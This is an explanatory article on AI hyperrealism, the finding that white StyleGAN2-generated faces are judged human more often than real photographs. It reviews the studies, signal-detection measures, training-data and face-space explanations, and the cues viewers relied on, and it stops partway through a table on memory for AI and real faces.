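# AI hyperrealism: the finding that white AI-generated faces are judged human more often than real faces

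## How the AI faces were made and how judgments of them are measured

AI hyperrealism is the tendency to judge AI-generated faces as human more often than photographs of real people. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reported it for white faces. In that study, 124 white adults in the United States judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human.

The AI faces in the experiment were images of people who do not exist, made by an image generator called StyleGAN2. The human faces were photographs of real people, taken from theiimage collection that StyleGAN2's developers had used to train it. Miller and colleagues took both sets from an earlier study in which viewers had seemed to be guessing which faces were real.

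### How a generator learns to make faces

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), the most common kind of image generator before text-to-image systems such as DALL-E and Midjourney. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a generated image or a real photograph and estimates which it is. After each batch of estimates, training adjusts the discriminator's numerical weights to make its estimates more accurate and the generator's to make them less accurate. The first images are speckle, but over many rounds they come to look like faces, because the discriminator is more likely to misclassify images that resemble the photographs. According to Farid's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, this continues until the discriminator can no longer tell the generator's images from real faces. The generator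 can then make a new face from any new list of random numbers, without the discriminator.

This procedure doesn't require faces to look average. A generator that captured the full variety of its training photographs would produce odd faces as often as they appear in those photographs. But Ivory and Nightingale point out in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* that GANs are prone to limited diversity, and that faces from the dense, best-learned middle of a generator's range are likely to be more symmetrical and have fewer visible flaws.

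StyleGAN2's design makes that middle easy to find. That design comes from the first StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced at the chip company Nvidia in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It starts with 512 random numbers, which a small network converts into a second list of 512, called *w*. A larger network then builds the picture in stages, from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024 pixels, and *w* controls the "style" at each stage. The early stages control pose, face shape and eyeglasses, the middle ones control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and the last ones mostly control color and fine texture. Separate random noise determines where individual hairs, freckles and pores appear.

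Users of StyleGAN can also trade variety for quality with what engineers call the truncation trick. They compute the average of *w* over many random inputs, written w̄, and pull each new face toward it:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The setting ψ normally lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the face is unchanged, and at 0 every input produces the same picture, a sort of average face. Karras and colleagues used a version of the trick with ψ = 0.7 for the sample faces they printed. A year later, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. They traced several characteristic blemishes of the first version to its architecture and training, and changed both to remove them.

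The 2018 work also supplied the photographs. Flickr-Faces-HQ, or FFHQ, is a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and its makers acknowledged that it inherits any biases Flickr has. Miller and colleagues report that about 69% of the faces are white. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) compared the perceived race of training photographs with that of GAN-generated faces, for FFHQ and for three sets with different shares of Black and white faces. It found that the generators preserved the proportions each time. This result concerns how many white faces a GAN generates, not how convincing they look.

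Diffusion models, the newer type of generator, have no discriminator. During training, developers add increasing amounts of random noise to each photograph, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a written description. Ivory and Nightingale note that diffusion models often produce more diverse images than GANs and cover their training images more evenly. So if GAN faces look human because they cluster around an average, diffusion faces may not produce the same effect.

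### The 2022 faces

Miller and colleagues reused images from Nightingale and Farid (2022), *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. Nightingale and Farid selected 400 StyleGAN2 faces, with 50 men and 50 women in each of four groups: Black, East Asian, South Asian and white. They screened out images with obvious flaws.

The researchers then matched each AI face with a real one, as described in *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), an abstract on the same experiment. They used a neural network to reduce every face to a short numerical description, then compared these descriptions to find the FFHQ photographs most similar to each AI face. From these they picked one by hand, avoiding photographs with a busy background or other people in the frame, which could reveal that the face was real.

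This matching strengthens the design. The human faces come from FFHQ, the collection used to train StyleGAN2, so viewers could not succeed just by spotting a different style of photography. But photographs chosen for their likeness to AI faces are probably not a random sample of FFHQ. If AI faces tend to be more average, the human faces matched to them may be too. Any difference in averageness between the two sets would then be smaller than the difference between StyleGAN2's faces and Flickr portraits in general.

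In the first experiment, 315 paid online viewers completed a brief tutorial with examples of real and synthetic faces. Each then classified 128 faces as real or synthetic, seeing them one at a time with no time limit. Half the faces were real, but the viewers did not know the proportion. The viewers were right 48.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A second group of 219 viewers learned about common rendering flaws beforehand and were told after each answer whether it was correct. They were still right only 59.0% of the time. Nightingale and Farid concluded, as their paper's title states, that people cannot tell the two kinds of face apart.

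### Why accuracy is not enough

Miller and colleagues kept the basic task. Each face stayed on the screen until the viewer chose "human" or "AI". The instructions defined a human as someone who exists in the real world, and a computer-generated face as a highly realistic picture of someone who does not.

Two rates describe viewers' answers: the percentage of human faces judged human and the percentage of AI faces judged human. Accuracy combines them into one number, which loses information. A person who always answers "human" scores 50% when half the faces are human, and a person who tosses a coin scores the same on average. Accuracy also averages over different kinds of face, so a total close to chance can hide a group of faces that viewers often misjudge. Miller and colleagues later found such a group among the white faces of the 2022 study. In their own results, viewers judged 51.1% of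 human faces and 65.9% of AI faces to be human, which gives an accuracy of 42.6%. Viewers were at chance on the human faces, and their errors on the AI faces brought the total below 50%. The accuracy figure alone would look like somewhat unlucky guessing.

Researchers therefore borrow a measure from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from noise. It is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

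d′ = z(rate of "human" answers to human faces) − z(rate of "human" answers to AI faces)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly −1. Someone who says "human" equally often to both kinds of face gets a d′ of zero, whether that rate is 20% or 90%. A positive d′ means the viewer tends to sort the faces correctly.

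A negative d′ means that the viewer judges AI faces human more often than real ones. One person can score slightly below zero by chance, but chance won't reliably push a large group's average below zero. Viewers with a truly negative d′ are detecting some difference between AI and human faces but mislabeling which is which. The headline rates give a d′ of z(0.511) − z(0.659), or about 0.03 − 0.41 = −0.38. Miller and colleagues instead calculated d′ for each viewer and averaged the results, which gave −0.49. The two figures differ because z is nonlinear.

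Response bias is a viewer's general leaning toward one answer, whatever the face. A common measure is c, the negative of the average of the same two z values. A c of zero means no leaning, and a negative c means a leaning toward "human". The headline rates give a c of about −0.22, which is a modest leaning.

For the 2022 experiment, Nightingale and colleagues reported a d′ of −0.09, which is what an accuracy of 48.2% implies if the two kinds of error are equally common. They also reported no response bias, based on a different index, β, which was 0.99, where 1 means no bias. This is weak evidence because, in the standard model, the logarithm of β equals d′ times c, so β stays close to 1 whenever d′ is close to zero, however strongly people favor one answer. Farid's statement that viewers made both kinds of error equally often is better evidence.

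### Studies that disagreed

Two other studies from the same period suggested that people do worse than chance. The first, *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2021), showed people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was which. This design removes response bias toward "human", since every pair contains exactly one human face. Over 1,000 pairs, accuracy averaged 49.1%. The researchers tested separately for performance above and below chance, and the below-chance test gave p = .033. A single two-sided test would have given about .07, which misses the usual .05 threshold for significance. In a second experiment, they removed the background and hair, and accuracy was 49.7%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A third experiment, which added artificial sunlight to the images, also gave 49.7%.

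Moreover, only half of the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2. The other half came from an older method that stitches together triangular patches from seven to ten photographs of real people. The results are weak evidence that viewers mistake GAN faces for human ones.

In *On the realness of people who do not exist*, Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022) showed faces one at a time, as Nightingale and Farid had, but for only three seconds each. In their first study, 107 people judged 50 GAN faces and 50 FFHQ photographs. With attractiveness and several other characteristics held constant, the odds of a "real" answer were 1.77 times as high for a GAN face as for a photograph. The mean d′ was −0.13, small but reliably below zero. The mean c was −0.36, so viewers also tended to answer "real" overall.

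The faces had been selected for realness, however. Before the study, a panel of four people rated 100 GAN faces for how real they looked, and the researchers kept the top 50. A second panel of four did the same for 100 photographs. Tucciarelli and colleagues defended the selection by arguing that anyone using a fake face to deceive would pick a good one. They also tested its effect by showing 116 new viewers faces from the whole pool. On the discarded faces d′ was 0.30, so viewers could tell real from fake to some extent. On the selected faces it was 0.05, no different from zero. Selection had clearly removed that ability, but this time it did not make viewers judge AI faces human more often than real ones. Nor did it in another of the team's experiments with the selected faces, where d′ was 0.15 in one group of viewers and 0.05 in the other.

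One well-known study had found that people told AI faces from real ones no better than chance, and two others had found weak signs that people call AI faces human too often. Miller and colleagues noticed that the three studies had used different mixes of races. They suspected that the effect was specific to white faces, and they drew on a much older theory of face perception to explain why.

### Face-space

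*A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race*, published by Tim Valentine in 1991, set out the theory, called face-space. It treats each face as a point in a space whose many dimensions are the features that tell faces apart. The average face lies at the center. Most people's features are close to average, so faces crowd together near the center and thin out toward the edges, where the distinctive ones are. An average face should seem familiar because it resembles many faces the viewer has already seen, but it should also be hard to remember because it is easily confused with them. A distinctive face has few neighbors and should be easier to remember. In one version of the theory, the brain codes each face by its direction and distance from the average. In another, it stores only individual faces, and the crowding alone explains these effects. Neither version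 specifies the dimensions, so researchers estimate a face's position indirectly, from people's ratings of how distinctive or memorable it looks or from measurements of its shape. Miller and colleagues proposed that StyleGAN2 places its faces, especially its white faces, closer to the center than real faces lie. The average *w* inside the generator suggests this idea, but that average is a property of the software. Only tests with viewers can establish whether faces near it also lie near the center of a human observer's face-space.

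## White AI faces judged human more often than real ones, and why race matters

Nightingale and Farid had noticed that viewers made more errors on white AI faces than on the others, but they had not pursued it. Their data were public, so Miller and colleagues could test their own suspicion about race before recruiting anyone. They took the answers of all 315 viewers in the first 2022 experiment and separated the white faces from the rest. Viewers had judged 69.5% of the white AI faces human, against 52.2% of the photographs of white people, and the average d′ for white faces was −0.59. For Black, East Asian and South Asian faces together, the figures were 50.5% for AI faces and 51.3% for photographs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

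A little arithmetic shows how the original analysis missed this. Viewers were right about 52.2% of the white photographs and 30.5% of the white AI faces, an accuracy of 41.4%. On the other three groups they were right about 51.3% of the photographs and 49.5% of the AI faces, or 50.4% overall. White faces made up a quarter of the 2022 set. If each viewer saw them in that proportion, total accuracy should be

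0.25 × 41.4% + 0.75 × 50.4% = 48.1%

which is almost exactly the 48.2% that Nightingale and Farid reported. Their viewers were guessing on three groups of faces and getting the fourth backwards. The same weighting gives error rates of about 55% on AI faces and 48% on photographs, so the two kinds of error were not quite as evenly balanced as Farid described them. White AI faces account for most of the imbalance.

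The racial difference is almost entirely in the AI faces. Viewers judged photographs of white and non-white people to be human at nearly the same rate. If they simply tended to see white faces as more human, they should have judged the white photographs human more often too.

### Experiment 1

Amy Dawel, the study's senior author, told the news site Live Science (*AI faces are 'more real' than human faces*) that the result surprised the team so much that they tried to replicate it. They recruited white US residents aged 18 to 50 through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or reported conditions that can affect face perception, such as autism, 124 viewers remained.

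The team reused the 200 white faces from the 2022 set, half of them AI and half human. Each viewer saw 100 of these, either all the men or all the women, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer. The table compares their judgments with those of the 2022 viewers. The accuracy column can be calculated from the other two.

| Viewers and faces | AI faces judged human | Human faces judged human | Accuracy |
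|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 viewers, white faces | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41.4% |
| 2022 viewers, non-white faces | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| Experiment 1, all (white) faces | 65.9% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
| Experiment 1, men's faces | 70.9% | 50.8% | 40.0% |
| Experiment 1, women's faces | 60.7% | 51.4% | 45.4% |

The three faces that viewers most often judged human were all AI-generated, and the top one fooled 93% of the people who saw it. Four of the five faces most often judged to be AI were photographs of real people. In the paper's *Supplemental Materials*, Miller, Steward and colleagues compared the average scores of the 100 AI faces with those of the 100 photographs and still found a large difference (0.88 standard deviations), so a few odd images did not produce the overall result. Experiment 1 therefore shows that the effect holds for new viewers, but it used the same images, so it cannot show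 that the effect holds for new faces.

AI hyperrealism appeared for both men's and women's faces but was stronger for men's, with a mean d′ of −0.65 against −0.33 for women's. The 2022 data had the same pattern. In Experiment 1, the direct comparison between AI men and AI women was barely significant (p = .048), partly because different viewers judged the two sets.

Across all faces, the mean d′ was −0.49, while the group rates give −0.38. The two differ because z stretches out extreme percentages. Suppose one viewer judges 90% of AI faces human and another judges 42% human. Their average rate is 66%, and z(0.66) is 0.41, but their separate z values, 1.28 and −0.20, average 0.54. Viewers' rates for human faces centered on 50%, where high and low z values roughly cancel, so averaging individual scores makes d′ more negative. The −0.49 therefore partly reflects how much viewers differed. About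 three quarters of them had a d′ below zero, while the best was right 80% of the time.

### Confident errors

Miller and colleagues also asked whether viewers could tell when they were wrong. People are probably less likely to look into the account behind a profile picture if they feel sure the picture is real. In earlier research on face recognition, people were less confident when they made errors, and the team expected the same here.

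Viewers who made more errors on human faces were less confident about them (r = −.24), but viewers who made more errors on AI faces were more confident about them (r = .39). Average confidence was nearly identical for the two kinds of face, at 64.8 and 64.6.

These seemingly conflicting correlations can describe the same people, because an error on an AI face is a "human" answer and an error on a human face is an "AI" answer. Both correlations mean that viewers who answered "human" more often were more confident. Perhaps people who see nothing suspicious in a face say "human" and feel sure of it. If so, the correlations reflect how people approach the task and don't show that the least able viewers are the most confident.

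The team also calculated meta-d′, which measures how well a viewer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses the same scale as d′ and is less affected by a tendency to report high confidence for every answer. Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of viewers, meaning they were more confident when wrong than when right. Viewers with a lower d′ tended to have a lower meta-d′ (r = .48). The team split viewers at zero on both measures and found that 51% combined poor performance with poor insight. Another 23% performed poorly but had good insight, 8% performed well but had poor insight, and 18% did well on both.

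Miller and colleagues called this a Dunning-Kruger effect, after the psychologists who reported in 1999 that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their ability. The usual explanation is that unskilled people lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes, but consistently relying on a misleading cue would produce much the same data.

A hypothetical viewer takes regular-looking faces for human and irregular ones for AI, and feels more confident the further a face lies from the borderline. The AI faces are more regular by half a standard deviation on average, which gives the viewer a d′ of −0.5, and the borderline is midway between the two averages. If the viewer reports high confidence only for faces more than one standard deviation from the borderline, 68% of the confident answers will be wrong, compared with 56% of the hesitant ones. The viewer can tell which faces are clear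 cases, but regularity is most misleading for those faces.

In the standard model, a viewer whose confidence draws on the same evidence as the answers has a meta-d′ equal to d′. The two measures should therefore normally have the same sign, as they did for 69% of viewers. Because each viewer judged only 100 faces, the signs would differ for some of the rest by chance. To show a failure of insight beyond this, the team would need to find that poor performers' meta-d′ falls below their own d′, which the correlation between the two measures cannot establish. Later evidence also fits the simpler account. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that where viewers performed above chance, confidence tracked accuracy for faces.

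Either way, feeling certain did not keep most people in Experiment 1 from mistaking white AI faces for real ones, and it may have made matters worse.

### The training-data explanation

Miller and colleagues suggest that this happens with white faces and not others because most faces in FFHQ are white. They put the share at 69%, after two of them each sorted about half of 1,046 randomly chosen images by apparent race and sex. One classed 71% of the faces as white and the other 66%. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* also reports 69%, based on 1,000 images labeled by paid online workers. The workers classed only 4% of the faces as Black and the remaining 27% as neither Black nor white.

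The explanation is that StyleGAN2 trained on more than twice as many white faces as all other faces combined, so it learned the common patterns of white faces best. It tends to reproduce the most common features in its training data, which makes its white faces more average than real ones. Average faces look familiar, and viewers take that familiarity as a sign that a face is real. The generator had fewer examples of other groups, so it made their faces less average, and viewers had no reason to judge them human more often than photographs of real people.

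How the 2022 faces were screened gives the explanation some support. Removing flawed images makes any set of AI faces look more real. But as Miller and colleagues point out, Nightingale and Farid applied the same standard to every race, so screening can't easily explain an effect limited to white faces. If StyleGAN2 had made more flawed non-white faces, screening would have removed more of them and narrowed the racial difference.

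Poorer matches between non-white AI faces and real photographs are unlikely to have created the asymmetry. Nightingale and Farid could probably find closer matches for white AI faces because FFHQ contains many more white photographs, but viewers judged the white and non-white photographs human about equally often.

The sex difference is harder to explain by the share of training images. According to the paper, white men make up 36% of FFHQ and white women 33%. If that share determined how human an AI face looks, the gap between AI and real faces should be about the same for both sexes. Instead, AI men were judged human more often than real men by 20 percentage points, while the gap for women was only 9 points. Something besides the number of training images seems to matter.

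The reanalysis also combined three groups whose shares of FFHQ are probably quite different. If a small share makes AI faces less convincing, Black AI faces should be the least convincing, but a single figure for all non-white faces cannot show whether they were.

### Retraining the generator

To show that the training data cause the effect, researchers would need to compare at least two generators that differ only in the racial mix of their training photographs. Miller and colleagues did not train any generators, but proposed that others compare a GAN trained on equal numbers of faces of each race with GANs each trained on one race. That comparison might also help settle whether people have a single face-space or a separate one for each group, which face-space theory leaves open.

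The closest existing experiment is in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, which came out a year earlier and had a different aim. Its team trained three copies of StyleGAN2-ADA on 12,000 photographs each, with different racial mixes: 80% Black and 20% white, evenly split, and 20% Black and 80% white. When workers judged single images real or fake, the team found no clear relationship between the training mix and the results. This task is the most like the one in Experiment 1, so the result counts against a strong effect of training share. However, the images were only 128 pixels square, so viewers could easily miss fine differences.

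A more sensitive test gave a different result. Workers picked which of two images was more likely to be fake, and the team used 54,000 such choices to rank 3,000 generated faces. After the team adjusted for how many white faces each generator made, 62% of the top 25 white faces came from the generator trained mostly on white faces and none came from the one trained mostly on Black faces. Among the top 25 Black faces, 57% came from the generator trained mostly on Black faces. This advantage almost disappeared in the top 500 for each race, where each generator supplied about a third of the faces. The racial mix of the training data seems to have affected a generator's best faces much more than its typical ones.

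The same team found a preference for white faces even when both photographs were real. Given one photograph of a Black person and one of a white person, workers chose the white person's as more likely to be real 55.2% of the time. The white photographs may have been better pictures, or the workers, whose race the team did not record, may have been biased. This result fits poorly with the 2022 data, in which white and non-white photographs did equally well. Perhaps comparing two people directly brings out a preference that judging one face at a time does not.

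### Other faces and other viewers

Experiment 1 included no non-white faces, so the original paper's only evidence for the racial asymmetry is the reanalysis. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides some separate support. The study used 80 new faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, of which 20 were non-white. Viewers tended to be better at telling AI faces from real ones when the faces were non-white, whatever the viewers' own ethnicity. Race was not the focus of the study, and the team reported this as a general tendency without a formal test. The result suggests that the asymmetry extends to new images, but it provides little evidence about the cause because StyleGAN3 was also trained on FFHQ.

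The asymmetry might also come from the viewers. People generally recognize faces of their own race better than others, and 73% of the 2022 viewers were white. Miller and colleagues compared white and non-white viewers' judgments of the white faces and found no significant difference in how often the two groups answered "human", or in how much that rate differed between AI and human faces.

That evidence is useful but not conclusive. Only about 85 viewers were non-white, and they may have differed considerably in how many white faces they saw as children, which the own-race advantage seems to depend on. As a precaution, the team recruited only white viewers for Experiment 1. The check also covered only white faces, so it could not show whether, for example, Black viewers find Black AI faces especially human.

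Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory*, tested 32 adults in Taiwan on 96 of the 2022 faces. They excluded anyone who had lived for more than three months in a mostly white country. Participants judged 54.7% of the white AI faces to be real, compared with 49.2% of the white photographs. For the other three racial groups of faces, they judged the photographs real more often than the AI faces. The effect for white faces may therefore not depend on the viewers being white. But each rate has a standard error of three to four percentage points, which is large relative to the 5.5-point gap.

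The Taiwanese viewers found Black AI faces about as convincing as other non-white ones, judging 51.8% of them real, compared with 50.3% of East Asian and 52.9% of South Asian AI faces. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but it offers no sign that AI faces are least convincing for the group least common in FFHQ.

Whatever its cause, this racial difference can make experiments that use AI faces harder to interpret. If a psychologist used StyleGAN2 faces to study racial bias in trust, the white faces would look especially human and the non-white faces would not. Any difference in trust could then come from the faces' race or from how human they look. Miller and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that viewers find their AI faces equally natural across races before using them.

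## The cues people used and the face-space explanation

At the end of Experiment 1, Miller and colleagues asked viewers what information they had used to judge the faces, then sorted the answers into themes, which gave 546 coded mentions. Specific facial features came up 88 times, including 43 mentions of the eyes and 20 of teeth. Image quality had 59 mentions, skin or wrinkles 55, and symmetry 41.

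Viewers did not always agree on what a cue meant. In examples from Miller and colleagues, one person took very bumpy teeth as a sign that a computer had made the face. Another usually answered "human" when teeth were visible, thinking that computers can't reproduce the irregularities of teeth. Attractiveness and uniqueness, the qualities that matter most in face-space theory, got only one mention each. Because people may not know what drives their judgments, the team also measured the faces.

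### Experiment 2

For Experiment 2, Miller and colleagues recruited 610 new participants to rate the 200 faces from Experiment 1. Each person rated either the male or the female faces on one attribute, usually from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very"). At least 20 people rated each face on each attribute. The team did not mention AI to participants and excluded 44 people who guessed that some faces were artificial, so suspicion is unlikely to have influenced the ratings.

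Four of the 14 attributes came from face-space theory: distinctiveness (the opposite of averageness), memorability, familiarity and attractiveness. Nine came from the viewers' comments, among them symmetry, smooth skin and how "alive" the eyes looked. The team included the last, apparent age, as a control.

The ratings matched what face-space theory predicts for faces near the center. AI faces looked less distinctive than photographs (39.9 against 52.6) and less memorable (44.0 against 55.2), but more familiar (31.4 against 21.9) and more attractive (56.5 against 41.6). The largest difference, however, was in how well proportioned the faces looked, an attribute taken from the comments. Raters gave AI faces 71.1 and photographs 50.2, a gap of 2.8 standard deviations.

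### The lens model

A difference between AI and human faces can mislead viewers only if they use it. To separate these two conditions, Miller and colleagues used a lens model, a kind of analysis that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. For each attribute it estimates two numbers across the 200 faces. The first, *a*, is how strongly the attribute is linked to the type of face. The second, *b*, is how strongly it is linked to the percentage of Experiment 1 viewers who judged the face human, with the face's type and the other 13 attributes held constant. Multiplying them gives the attribute's contribution to the overall effect:

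total effect = direct effect + sum of all the products *a* × *b*

The direct effect is the part of the total effect that the 14 attributes don't explain. The team coded AI faces as 0 and photographs as 1, so a negative *a* means AI faces have more of the attribute, and a negative total effect means viewers judged AI faces human more often.

Proportions are the clearest example. AI faces looked better proportioned (*a* = −.81), and viewers more often judged well-proportioned faces human (*b* = .58). The product is −.47, so this cue strongly misled viewers. Apparent age, eye contact and genuine happiness contributed almost nothing. The table lists the main attributes, starting with those on which AI and human faces differed most.

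| Attribute | *a* (negative = higher in AI faces) | *b* (positive = judged human more often) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | −.81 | .58 | −.47 |
| Distinctive | .68 | .01 | .00 |
| Symmetrical | −.68 | −.22 | .15 |
| Memorable | .64 | −.15 | −.10 |
| Image quality | −.60 | −.10 | .06 |
| Consistent lighting | −.56 | −.12 | .07 |
| Attractive | −.54 | −.28 | .15 |
| Familiar | −.52 | .21 | −.11 |
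| Expressive | .19 | .31 | .06 |
| Alive in the eyes | −.15 | .34 | −.05 |
| Smooth-skinned | −.11 | −.56 | .06 |

Viewers used proportions, familiarity and memorability the wrong way, and these cues together contributed −0.67. They used attractiveness, symmetry and lighting the right way, treating attractive, symmetrical and consistently lit faces as more likely to be AI, but this contributed only +0.37, too little to offset the errors.

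Miller and colleagues list distinctiveness, image quality and expressiveness as useful cues that viewers ignored. This is clearly true of distinctiveness but doubtful for expressiveness, because viewers did judge expressive faces human more often (*b* = .31, statistically significant). AI and human faces didn't differ enough in expressiveness for this to help viewers much.

Viewers treated smooth skin as a sign of AI almost as strongly as they treated good proportions as a sign of a human, and skin was among the things they mentioned most. But raters found AI skin barely smoother than real skin, so smoothness was almost no help in telling the faces apart.

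The attributes overlap, which makes their individual effects hard to interpret. In the model, good proportions predicted that a face would be judged human, while symmetry predicted that it would be judged artificial. These opposite results may arise because the figure for symmetry compares faces that are equally well proportioned, attractive and so on, and such comparisons can give results that neither attribute would give alone. "Well proportioned" is also vague, and some raters may have given high marks to any face with nothing odd about it. If so, the link between proportions and looking human, the strongest in the model, shows little more than that normal-looking faces seem human. The team did not test whether altering a face's proportions changed viewers' answers.

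### Sorting the faces by computer

Miller and colleagues then used the average ratings to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on nine tenths of the faces and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every face. It correctly identified 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 photographs, an accuracy of 94%.

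The program may not have needed all 14 attributes. If the ratings of proportions roughly follow two bell curves 2.8 standard deviations apart, a cutoff halfway between them would sort about 92% of the faces correctly. In that case, proportions, the cue that misled viewers most, would have been nearly enough to tell AI faces from real ones if viewers had interpreted them the opposite way.

The program's 94% accuracy is not directly comparable to the viewers' 42.6% in Experiment 1. The program used ratings averaged across 20 or more people for each face, which cancels out much of the individual error, and it was trained on faces labeled AI or human. Viewers had only their own impressions and no feedback. The AI faces also all came from StyleGAN2, so the program's rule might fail on faces from another generator.

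### How much does averageness explain?

The lens model gives a total effect of −0.41 and a direct effect of −0.22, so the 14 attributes together account for −0.19, slightly less than half of the total. Miller and colleagues write that the attributes explain the majority. That would be true of the six significant cues alone, which add up to −0.30, but the other eight offset about 0.11 of that. The split is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −0.40 to −0.03, so the attributes might explain nearly all of the total effect or almost none of it.

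The paper also reports that the ratings explain 62% of the variance in how often viewers judged each face human. This figure covers differences among all 200 faces, including those between one photograph and another, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap between AI faces and photographs the ratings explain.

The results for averageness fit poorly with the face-space explanation. AI faces were clearly less distinctive, but distinctiveness had almost no link to viewers' answers (*b* = .01). The other three face-space attributes partly cancel out, since familiarity and memorability together contribute −.21 and attractiveness contributes +.15. All four contribute only about −.06 to the total of −.41.

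Miller and colleagues reply that viewers overlooked averageness but misused cues associated with it, including proportions. This is reasonable, because an average face has average proportions almost by definition. The figure of .01 holds proportions, familiarity and the other qualities constant, so if averageness affects judgments through those qualities, its effect would appear in their estimates instead. But the same data also fit a simpler account: StyleGAN2 makes well-proportioned faces, and viewers think such faces look human, whether or not they are near the center of a viewer's face-space.

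### Super-recognizers

Most of the same team later tested whether super-recognizers, people with exceptional ability to recognize human faces, do better. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 super-recognizers with 89 motivated controls. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the controls had above-average but not exceptional face skills, and that everyone judged 200 white faces, half of them AI-generated. Super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time and controls 50.7%.

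The images were probably those of Experiment 1, because the number of faces, their race and the way they were matched are all the same. ANU Reporter's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* also credits the AI faces in its illustration to *PNAS*, the journal that published the 2022 study. Dunn and colleagues say that super-recognizers beat a "typical sample" by 15%. Fifteen points below 57.3% is 42.3%, very close to the accuracy in Experiment 1, so that sample was probably the original 124 viewers. If so, the study provides evidence about new viewers but not new faces.

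Because half the faces were human, these accuracy figures also show how much more often people judged one kind of face human than the other. Super-recognizers judged real faces human about 15 percentage points more often than AI faces. In Experiment 1, participants judged AI faces human more often, by the same margin. The controls judged the two kinds of face human at rates only about one point apart, so as a group they did not show AI hyperrealism.

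Dunn and colleagues measured averageness without relying on ratings. They used neural networks trained to identify people, which describe each face as a set of numbers that can serve as its position in a face-space. AI faces were closer to the center than photographs of real faces. Super-recognizers were more likely to judge a face AI the closer it was to the center, but controls showed no such pattern. According to Dolan, the controls instead tended to judge older-looking faces to be real.

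Dolan also describes a simulation in which pooling the answers of eight super-recognizers raised accuracy significantly, while pooling those of eight controls did not help. This suggests that super-recognizers pick up a weak but real signal, which becomes clearer when their errors cancel out.

The study supports the claim that StyleGAN2's faces are unusually average, but not the claim that viewers take averageness as a sign that a face is human. Super-recognizers took it as a sign that a face was AI-generated, and controls apparently didn't use it either way. The controls are not an ideal test, though, because they didn't show hyperrealism. Viewers who do show it would be a better test, and the best available figure for those in Experiment 1 is .01, from the lens model.

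### Measuring the shape of faces

Ivory and Nightingale measured averageness from the shape of the face alone. They used all 400 AI faces and 400 photographs from the 2022 study, plus 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, such as points around the eyes and mouth. After adjusting for position, size and tilt, the researchers averaged the photographs' landmarks for each combination of race and sex. They then calculated how far each face was from its group's average.

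The mean distance from the average face was 0.053 for photographs, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 faces and 0.047 for Firefly faces. Both kinds of AI face were reliably more average than the photographs, even though each photograph had contributed to the average and so pulled it slightly closer. Still, the difference was only about half a standard deviation, much less than the 1.85 standard deviations between AI and human faces in Miller and colleagues' distinctiveness ratings.

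Ivory and Nightingale then checked whether averageness predicted how accurately viewers in an earlier study had classified each face. If averageness makes a face look human, AI faces that are more average should fool more people. They tested 24 groups, one for each combination of source, race and sex, and found no significant relationship in any of them. They concluded that averageness had minimal influence on accuracy.

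That conclusion is a little too strong. Each group had only 50 faces, so a modest relationship would be easy to miss. In all eight StyleGAN2 groups, accuracy fell as averageness rose, by between 1 and 5 percentage points per standard deviation. If there were no relationship, all eight groups would trend in the same direction less than 1% of the time. A single test of all the StyleGAN2 faces together might well have found an effect.

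The effect would be small, though. For white StyleGAN2 faces, accuracy fell by about 3 points for each standard deviation increase in averageness. These faces are perhaps half a standard deviation more average than photographs, which would make viewers judge them human only 1.5 points more often. The gap in Experiment 1 was 15 points, so averageness of shape, at least as landmarks measure it, can't account for much of it.

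### Remembering AI faces

If AI faces are unusually average, face-space theory predicts that they will be harder to remember. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico appeared to find the opposite in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026). They used 32 AI faces from the website Generated Photos and 32 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a collection made for research. All the faces were white, and the researchers converted them to grayscale and cropped out the hair.

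Fifty-four people rated the attractiveness of half the faces, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 72.9% of the time when the face they had seen was AI-generated and 66.6% when it was a photograph.

The results for different kinds of pair change the picture:

| Face seen before | New face | Correct |
|---|---|---|
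| AI | AI | 65.5% |
| Human | Human | 74.8% |
| AI | Human | 79.8% |
| Human | AI | 58.2% |

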